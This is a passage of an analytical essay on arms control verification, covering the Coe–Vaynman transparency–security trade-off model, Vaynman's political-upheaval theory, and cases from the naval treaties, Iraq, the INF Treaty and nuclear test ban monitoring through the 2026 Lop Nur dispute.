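| Agreement | Time since the disaster | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | 5 months (Chernobyl) | Ask for more information; offer or refuse help |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 8 years (Chernobyl) | Read and question national reports |
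| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | 4 years (Fukushima) | Use the peer review of the 1994 convention |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 5 years (COVID-19) | Read national reports; a joint mechanism may make recommendations |

The slower negotiations added reporting and peer review but no right to visit anything. The IAEA already had inspectors in 1986, who checked that civilian nuclear material wasn't being diverted to weapons, and the Soviet Union had agreed the year before to open some of its civilian plants to them. Governments could have built on this arrangement, so a shortage of inspectors doesn't explain why the nuclear agreements left inspection out.

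A defender of the window explanation can reply that slow talks lose the public pressure that might have overcome objections. Clark and Sirleaf observed in 2024 that political momentum had waned and leaders had moved on to other issues. The reply is plausible, but it lets defenders blame haste for a weak treaty reached after five months and delay for one reached after five years, so testing the explanation requires a case that could contradict it.

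A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in late April 2026 and an Ebola emergency, which WHO declared on 17 May, put epidemics back in the news. The Independent Panel's *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) cited both outbreaks to press for the annex. Five days after the Ebola declaration, governments gave themselves another year to negotiate. Neither outbreak was anything like COVID-19, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that renewed alarm doesn't settle a dispute over who pays and who benefits.

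### Warning instead of checking

In Chernobyl's case, a simpler explanation is that the negotiators left out inspection because the problem they faced didn't call for it. Other governments were angry in April 1986 because nobody had warned them. Earlier notice would have given them more time to test milk, for example, and keep children indoors. The notification convention's preamble likewise says that states should provide information early so that others can limit the consequences across borders. A large radioactive release is also hard to hide, as the alarms at Forsmark showed.

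I find this convincing for the notification convention taken alone. It works less well for reactor safety, where neighbours want to know whether a plant will have an accident, and radiation detectors can't show that until it's too late. It fails for COVID-19, because the panel that reviewed the disaster asked for a right of access and governments rejected it.

A related argument is that accident-prone states have no motive to cheat. No government wants its reactors to explode or its citizens to fall ill, so safety agreements mostly help countries do what they already want. Assistance and peer review may therefore achieve more than inspectors, especially where a country lacks money or expertise.

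But a government that wants to avoid accidents can still want to hide one, as the Soviet delay showed. A more recent example came in autumn 2017, when stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium in the air. A team led by Olivier Masson concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no other government had a right to inspect the site. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so it is debatable whether the convention required any notice, but the case shows how much discretion it leaves to governments.

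Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. The next government in that position has a reason to delay its report. A safety regulator may also save money by tolerating an old plant while its neighbours bear some of the risk. Governments therefore have some incentive to cheat, though it is usually weaker than in arms control.

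### When a crisis helps serious negotiation

Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the period after a crisis can be particularly favourable for arms control, because adversaries want to stabilise their relationship quickly and look for something constructive to do together. His examples are 1963 and the mid-1980s. The test ban talks had begun in the late 1950s, and delegations kept meeting even when they had no prospect of success. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides finished a treaty within months.

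The mid-1980s are the better example of a crisis followed by verification. In the autumn of 1983, Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. The Soviet Union also broke off arms talks, then decided to resume them in 1985. In 1987 the INF Treaty stationed inspectors outside missile plants. But Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the war scare can't fully explain the treaty, and four years is a long time for a policy window to stay open.

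Sokov's account is compatible with Kingdon's. In both, a crisis creates political will, and what governments do with it depends on what negotiators have already prepared. In 1963 negotiators had a version of the test ban that needed no inspectors, and governments signed it. In 1986 the IAEA had guidelines on notification and assistance. If a tested inspection plan had been ready in either year, the short window might have been long enough to adopt it, provided governments could accept foreign inspectors without exposing secrets they wanted to keep.

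## Why governments refuse inspectors: the conflict between transparency and security

A government that expects its rival to cheat has good reason to want inspectors, and one that intends to comply could reassure its rival by letting them in. Fear of cheating therefore doesn't explain why governments leave inspection out of treaties, and haste is only part of the reason. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why a government that intends to comply would still refuse inspectors.

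Governments refuse inspectors because they fear the inspectors will see too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base and what else it contains. Access that proves compliance can also reveal useful secrets, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement must allow enough access to convince one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspected side becomes easier to defeat.

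### A game between two states

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman use a game to work out the consequences. State B could arm, and state A wants to know whether it is. In each period, they divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. A either offers B a share or acts against B at some loss to itself, such as through war, sanctions, a covert campaign against B's government or its own arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on arming. The game repeats until conflict ends it.

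Without an agreement, B arms, because a stronger B can demand a larger share. A then has to concede more, arm in response or attack. Both sides could do better if B stayed unarmed in return for a larger share, which A would withdraw if it detected any cheating.

Suppose first that B admits nobody, so A relies on its own spies and satellites. An agreement is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

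where:

- δ is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today
- λ is the chance that one period of arming succeeds
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded
- S is the surplus, the amount the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict
- k is what one period of arming costs B
- W is the value of conflict to B once it has armed
- V is what B gets if A catches it and the agreement collapses.

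The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from it, minus the cost. The left side is what B risks losing. B loses its reward if A detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that a finished weapon can't stay secret.

### The floor: how good detection has to be

In an invented example, δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05 and S = 1, and success is worth 5 to B, so W − V = 5. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.40. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. For this to reach 0.40, τ must be at least 0.31/0.81, or about 0.38.

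B would face a 38% chance of detection in every period, so if it kept trying, it would have only a little more than a one-in-five chance of finishing its weapon before A caught it.

If the weapon matters more, so that W − V = 8, the temptation rises to 0.67 and the required chance of detection to about 0.72. This minimum also rises if B can arm faster. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance much less when each side already has 100. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, since warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

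### The ceiling: how much access is safe

If A's own intelligence leaves τ below the floor, B can raise it by letting inspectors in. This would always work if inspections had no other consequences. When detection is certain, the agreement in the example holds as long as the gain from arming is no more than about 10.6. The gain can't exceed that, because everything the two sides are dividing, now and in future, is worth only 10. Fear of cheating alone therefore never rules out an agreement in this model.

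Access becomes a problem when it improves A's prospects in a conflict. Past some level of openness, A would do better to attack or race ahead with what it has learned than to keep the agreement. B foresees this and refuses. An agreement with inspectors therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δC − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here C is the value of conflict to A while B is open to inspection. The left side is the sum of what each state could get by abandoning the agreement. A could start a conflict while it still benefits from access, and B could expel the inspectors and then arm. The right side is the total to be divided. If the left side is larger, no division will satisfy both states.

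To illustrate the ceiling with numbers, suppose conflict without inspectors' access would be worth 8 to A and 1 to B, which again leaves a surplus of 1. A can detect 20% of attempts unaided. Each 10 percentage points of detection that inspectors add shifts some of the value of conflict from B to A.

| Situation | Gain from arming | Shift to A per extra 10 points | Floor | Ceiling | Agreement possible? |
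|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets near the weapon | 5 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Many secrets near the weapon | 5 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.39 | No |
| Few secrets, more powerful weapon | 8 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.46 | No |

The floors are slightly higher than before because access gives A a better alternative to the agreement, leaving less to reward B with. In the first situation, any detection rate between 0.41 and 0.76 would work. In the other two, every level of access is either too low to convince A or too high for B to risk, so the two sides reach no agreement, even though both would gain from one.

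Whether a government accepts inspectors thus depends as much on what else they would see as on the weapon itself. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb with a ban on turning the material into weapons. Production is slow, hard to disguise and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to enter many military bases to check for it.

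### Battleships but not bombers

The leading naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress and nobody could hide an extra one. Britain's naval command, the Admiralty, considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. It accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected them to notice large ones. Italy did build heavy cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit.

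The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reserves. Because outsiders couldn't tell how much of this capacity was meant for war, France insisted on inspections.

Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it depended on other countries not knowing this. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had promised to help defend France against German attack, and inspections would have shown France how little help Britain could give. The United States feared that inspections would let Japan learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

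Coe and Vaynman also checked whether governments had chosen to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. They found little support for this in the official papers, and governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive.

The claim that inspections would have worked if governments had accepted them is the weak point in this case. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed that Allied inspectors had successfully monitored Germany in the 1920s. But if the 1944 study of German concealment was right, ordinary inspections might never have revealed enough to detect violations of limits on armies and aircraft, and Britain's secrets weren't the only obstacle.

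### Iraq and its inspectors, 1991–2003

Iraq obstructed inspectors for years while it had weapons programmes to hide, and continued after it gave them up. In 1991, soon after inspectors discovered its secret nuclear programme, it destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, covered up the evidence and declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. It admitted much more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected. Coe and Vaynman judge that the programmes had ended by 1996, though Iraq planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

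Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organization had concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam from assassins. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his advisers discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

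American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, including sites belonging to its security services. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, four months before the invasion.

A book chapter on the same period, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, argues instead that Iraq held back mainly because Saddam came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, he complained that Iraq had handed over everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. On this account, each new admission would anger Iraq's opponents and embarrass its defenders at the United Nations without bringing any relief.

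The two explanations call for different remedies. Iraq needed inspections that revealed less about Saddam's security if access was the danger, and a credible promise to lift the sanctions if they were otherwise never going to end. The 1991 recording supports the sanctions explanation for the early years, when Iraq had weapons secrets to protect and inspectors had not yet turned to the palaces. The choice of sites that Iraq later obstructed supports the access explanation. *Sanctions with Inspectors* also finds evidence that fear for the regime mattered, especially from 1998, after the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone.

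Neither source finds evidence for the popular theory that Saddam kept people guessing in order to deter Iran.

In the model's terms, the two governments never reached a deal. Yet the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* records that inspectors eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities without its full cooperation. Inspectors can disarm a defeated country without convincing the winner that they have done so.

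### The two rounds of INF talks

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the most useful case because the same two governments first failed to agree and then succeeded. Both wanted to limit intermediate-range missiles, especially the Soviet SS-20, which could reach most of Europe, and the American Pershing II. Satellites could count fixed silos, which had been enough to verify SALT I, but the SS-20 travelled on a mobile launcher that could move at night.

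The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at facilities connected with the missiles. The Soviet Union regarded this as spying. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American plants about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory, according to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article. The CIA favoured dropping on-site inspections altogether.

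Coe and Vaynman place the demand in the first round of talks, which collapsed in 1983, but the news reports they cite for it date from 1987, the year of the treaty. Washington was evidently still arguing about it then. According to a later book by Vaynman, verification headed the list of unresolved issues that President Reagan's advisers brought to him on 10 September 1987. The two governments signed the treaty three months later.

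The hardest problem was the factory at Votkinsk, which had made the SS-20, a missile the treaty would ban. The factory would keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had the same first stage and looked alike from outside. If American inspectors opened every canister, they would learn far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept.

In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor the exits of a missile factory. By 1986 Sandia was working on specific designs, and it built a full-scale site to test them. This work led to portal monitoring at one factory on each side. At the Votkinsk gate, an X-ray scanner measured the second stage of a missile through its canister, which was enough to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without revealing the rest of the missile. The Soviets later complained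 that the scanner recorded images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

The treaty also allowed inspectors to visit other declared sites, sometimes at short notice, and to watch the missiles being destroyed. American negotiators accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

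Soviet leaders had begun to change their minds before they saw the scanner work, so it doesn't fully explain the shift. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of conventional forces because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would mostly embarrass the military. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, which was more than the United States wanted.

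Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a new, lower estimate of the risks of inspection. But leaders who want a treaty have a motive to decide that inspections are harmless, so the wish for a treaty may have led to the new estimate rather than the other way around.

### Vaynman's alternative: political upheaval

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) puts more weight on domestic politics. It argues that arms control becomes more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a country's future policy hard to predict. Other governments only have to become less sure of what they believed before, even if they don't think the change is for the better.

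The effect depends on how friendly the two countries were beforehand. Friendly states may restrain themselves informally, without checking one another. If one of them becomes unpredictable, the other hedges by seeking a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Hostile states start with no agreement, because each expects the other to cheat. If one becomes less sure that the other will cheat, it may risk a treaty, but only with intensive monitoring.

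A simple calculation shows why greater uncertainty about a state's intentions can make verification worthwhile with both rivals and friends. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 if a rival complies and nothing if it doesn't, and inspections impose a burden of 2 either way. If there is a 10% chance that the rival is willing to comply, the expected benefit is 1, less than the burden, so the treaty isn't worth having. If a new leader raises the chance to 40%, the expected benefit is 4 and the treaty is worth trying, even though the rival is still more likely than not to cheat. Similarly, if reports from a friendly state impose a burden of 2 and would prevent a loss of 10 from betrayal, they aren't worthwhile when the chance of betrayal is 10% but are when it is 40%.

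Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, tested the theory on agreements from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes, and the kind of monitoring depended on the parties' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts. The book's main example of taking a risk is the INF Treaty, and its example of hedging is the 1999 Lahore Declaration, in which India and Pakistan agreed on measures such as notice of missile tests after both had changed governments.

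The Soviet record also fits this theory poorly. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982, Yuri Andropov in 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in 1985, yet the first two successions produced no treaty. Vaynman discusses how Gorbachev's arrival differed from the earlier changes. To the extent that it differed because Gorbachev wanted agreements, it is weaker evidence that uncertainty itself leads to treaties. A statistical link between new leaders and treaties has the same weakness, since some new leaders come to power intending to negotiate.

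The two accounts are partly compatible. Vaynman's book treats the exposure of weaknesses as one drawback of monitoring, and political change can make a government willing to accept a drawback it would have rejected before. In the INF case, it is plausible that Gorbachev's rise made both governments willing to try inspections and that the scanner gave them a method they could accept.

### What each theory predicts after a disaster

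Neither theory deals with disasters directly, but both have implications for them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, harm makes an agreement more valuable by showing what losses the parties could avoid, but it doesn't change what inspectors would see. An inspector at a military plant would learn as much after a reactor accident as before it, and a rival could use that knowledge just as well. We should therefore expect governments to want an agreement more after a disaster but to look for one that requires little access, as they did in 1986.

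A near miss between rivals may do more than that. In the last row of the table above, the floor of 0.78 was well above the ceiling of 0.46. Suppose a war scare convinces both governments that a conflict would leave each of them 0.2 worse off than they had thought, while the gain from arming stays at 8. The floor falls to about 0.50 and the ceiling rises to about 0.86. An agreement with inspectors becomes possible because A now has more to lose by misusing what it learns.

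This implies that war scares should produce inspections more often than accidents do. The Cuban missile crisis is poor support for that, since neither the hotline nor the 1963 test ban included inspections. The crisis may not have shifted the values far enough, but nobody can measure them well enough to check.

In Vaynman's theory, a disaster matters if it unsettles politics, for example by bringing down a government or setting off protests. Friendly states would then be expected to agree to light monitoring, and rivals to intensive monitoring. Chernobyl doesn't fit this well. East and West were rivals and a new Soviet leader had made Moscow hard to predict, yet they agreed only to notify other states of accidents. But the theory is about military agreements, where states gain more by cheating than they would under a convention on accident warnings.

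### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes over verification reflect the same trade-off between transparency and security, because without that trade-off a government could accept whatever level of inspection its most suspicious faction wanted. This argument fits American debates about Soviet cheating fairly well, but it fits the Soviet Union in 1986 less well, because inspections there threatened the generals' reputation more than the country's security.

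Iraq's leadership couldn't fully control what its officials disclosed. *Sanctions with Inspectors* draws on the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who calls this the "cheater's dilemma." Subordinates feared that a new admission would anger Saddam even when they had permission to make it. A government in that position might decide to be open and still fail to convince anyone.

Coe and Vaynman also leave out the cost of monitoring, which they consider negligible next to the cost of weapons or war. This is reasonable for the superpowers but less safe where an agreement saves little. In the worked example, a monitoring cost of 0.1 per period would use up the entire surplus. Their evidence that thorough inspection is affordable includes the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, but the group's budget excludes the cost of the military occupation it worked under.

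The model's most serious omission is false alarms. A may miss cheating but never accuses an honest B. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results, though a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain. But even a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period would give an honest state a 40% chance of losing the agreement within 10 periods, if every alarm ended it. Their Iraqi case ended with a false alarm, when American intelligence concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had weapons programmes, largely from past behaviour and without direct evidence.

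In the basic model, only one side can arm. The online appendix extends the model to two, with broadly similar results, but the required detection rate can change a great deal. If both states face the temptation in the first example and the surplus is still 1, each needs a detection rate of about 0.88 against the other, up from 0.38. If the surplus doubles because both stop arming, the required rate returns to 0.38.

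The historical evidence is also narrower than it may appear. The arms races Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They judge the severity of the trade-off mainly from what policymakers wrote and said, and officials may cite secrecy when they have other reasons to refuse inspections. Still, Britain's fear of exposing its empty stores appears in private government papers, where officials had less reason to invent a pretext.

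Under the model, states may also be able to ease the conflict in three ways. First, an outside inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Second, negotiators can choose what to inspect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, by Coe and Vaynman's account, none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets. Third, better satellites and sensors raise the chance of detecting violations without anyone entering a building, so a state can meet the floor while keeping its secrets.

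## Violations that can be seen from outside: nuclear tests, missile silos and the ozone layer

Some violations leave a signal that other countries can detect without entering the violator's territory, such as radioactive dust, a tremor or a hole dug for a missile. Satellites and sensors can replace inspectors only if there is such a signal. This is the first condition under which governments have accepted verification, and it largely avoids the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. But other countries also have to work out what caused the signal and who was responsible, which is often harder than detecting it.

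### Fallout and the first test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

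The alarm grew as people learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was getting into children's milk. Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that this made the test ban talks popular with the public. (Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START.)

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because it produces a pressure wave, radio waves and debris that the wind carries across borders. Yet the first test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo, partly because negotiators were trying to ban underground tests as well.

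### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In September 1957 the United States carried out a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier in Nevada, the first underground explosion whose radioactive products all stayed in the ground. If no debris escapes, outsiders have to rely on seismic waves to detect a test. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) adds that the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of similar size that day, so even the corrected figure was generous.

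An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce more shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart when many stations record a large event. They can also rule out an explosion if the source is deeper than anyone could have put a bomb. When only one or two stations record a small event, the evidence may fit either cause.

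Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. This Conference of Experts agreed that tests in the air and the oceans would be easy to detect. For underground tests, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about 10 seismic sensors. Governments never built the network, which would have correctly identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the other 10%, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 events a year and the American experts at 100.

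Even that network might have missed a test muffled by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb inside a large underground cavity. The explosion then shakes the surrounding rock less than it would if the bomb were packed tightly against it. The NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, compares a decoupled test to a stealth aircraft that looks small on radar (NNSA, 2026).

### Three inspections or seven

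By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no technical expert had produced either one. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so they might not have reached a test ban even if they had agreed on five inspections.

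The usefulness of three or seven inspections depended on how many suspicious tremors there were. The table uses the two estimates from 1958 and assumes that inspectors choose among these tremors at random. Each percentage is the chance that they visit the site of at least one real test.

| Unexplained events a year | Secret tests among them | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
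| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |

Three inspections under the Soviet estimate would have been about twice as likely to find a test as seven under the American one. The disagreement about earthquakes therefore mattered more than the disagreement about the number of inspections. Inspectors would have had better odds than these, because they would have gone to the most suspicious events first. But the estimates relied on a network of about 170 posts that didn't exist.

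Moscow had its own reason to keep the number low. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the Soviet Union regarded monitoring military activity without disarmament as espionage.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because only a ban on those would have required inspectors.

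This narrower ban stopped most of the fallout that had frightened the public and contaminated milk, but it let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions to date were underground. The arms race continued, and a comprehensive ban took another 33 years.

Outside observation can fail even for tests in the atmosphere. In September 1979 an American satellite built to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a test, over the southern oceans. A White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many other specialists think it was, and most of them suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help. No government has admitted to a test.

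### Who decides what is adequate

In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studies the test ban talks from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's and finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy made a stable agreement harder to reach. As Daley explains the argument, technical evidence can show what instruments detect, how difficult evasion would be and how often false alarms occur, but not how much of the remaining risk a government should accept, so what counts as "adequate" verification has to be settled politically.

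Decoupling means muffling a nuclear test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in a particular kind of rock, or whether a cheat could build the cavity and contain the gases unnoticed. The two sides judged this uncertainty by different standards, neither of which followed from the seismology. Opponents of a test ban assumed everything would go well for the cheat, and said any remaining chance of success ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and the consequences of being caught.

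A separate article with the same main title, *The politics of verification* (1993), makes a harsher accusation about later talks. It argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring to delay a complete ban, and that the main obstacle was that several administrations were unwilling to restrict testing further.

In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build NORSAR, a large group of seismic sensors in south-eastern Norway. A book published by the Norwegian institute PRIO reports that researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had registered every test. This is only limited evidence that sensors would detect a secret test, because underground tests were legal and neither country had much reason to muffle them.

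Gallagher's argument is consistent with the science having been important. In 1958, no network could have reliably identified a one-kiloton underground explosion, regardless of what politicians were willing to accept. Better instruments narrowed the range of reasonable disagreement but never eliminated it.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists designed the monitoring system for a comprehensive nuclear test ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. According to Console, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after one meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, and it usually met for four weeks a year.

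By 1978 the group had outlined a network of more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to analyse it. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that this outline became the basis of the network in the 1996 treaty. For political reasons the group could work only on seismology, and its work did not commit any government to negotiate, which probably made it easier for rivals to take part.

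The group also ran three large trials:

| Trial | Participation | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Stations sent measurements taken from their recordings to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Computers exchanged digital data, and Canberra became a fourth centre |
| 1995–2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, with 60 countries taking part | Primary stations sent data continuously to a single centre |

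The early trials depended on slow equipment. In the 1970s stations sent short bulletins by telex, at 80 bits a second. The present network handles 36 gigabytes a day.

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, as UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* records. The group's work is the clearest case of negotiators having a tested verification plan ready when a treaty became politically possible. The end of the Cold War, rather than a disaster, made the treaty possible. That came 16 years after the group had outlined its system, so the lack of a design didn't delay the treaty in those years.

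### What the network can detect

The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, of which 307 were certified and operating in February 2026, according to the organisation that runs the network (CTBTO, 2026). Besides seismic stations, the network includes sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

The CTBTO's monitoring network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017 (CTBTO, 2026). It can sometimes detect much smaller events near known test sites, where analysts can compare a faint signal with earlier ones. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) describes more than 20 tremors near the North Korean site between January and October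 2021. Most were below magnitude 3, and only two stations could detect them.

The treaty still isn't in force because all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology must ratify it, and nine haven't. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) notes that some senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in China and Russia, but also worried about keeping American weapons reliable without tests. A better monitoring network would have addressed only their doubts about verification.

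The sensors operate anyway. But the treaty's on-site inspections, meant for events that the sensors can't explain, aren't available until it takes effect.

### The disputed tremors at Lop Nur

In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. DiNanno said China had used decoupling to hide the test and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

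The CTBTO responded the same day, saying it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it added that its instruments had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that these data alone couldn't establish the cause. The two statements are consistent, but the first was more useful to China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna cited that first statement as a rebuttal.

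NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. It warned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

SWP, a German foreign policy institute, thinks Germany should take the accusation seriously. It cites an American estimate that the signal corresponds to about 10 tons of TNT. Decoupling in rock can weaken a signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real explosion might have been 200 to 400 tons. SWP says the second tremor could have been the cavity collapsing. This reasoning is coherent, but the larger figure is correct only if the explosion was decoupled, which the figure is supposed to help prove. SWP also calls the tremors explosions, which neither CTBTO nor NORSAR does.

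An inspection might settle the matter, though evidence from 2020 may have faded. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty that would allow one. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that an American official also said China had refused to have seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the ones the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. SWP reports that China and Russia declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada site.

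The United States and China now seem more interested in access. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported in October that the two were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls for voluntary measures at test sites until the treaty takes effect. The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to study the signals of decoupled explosions.

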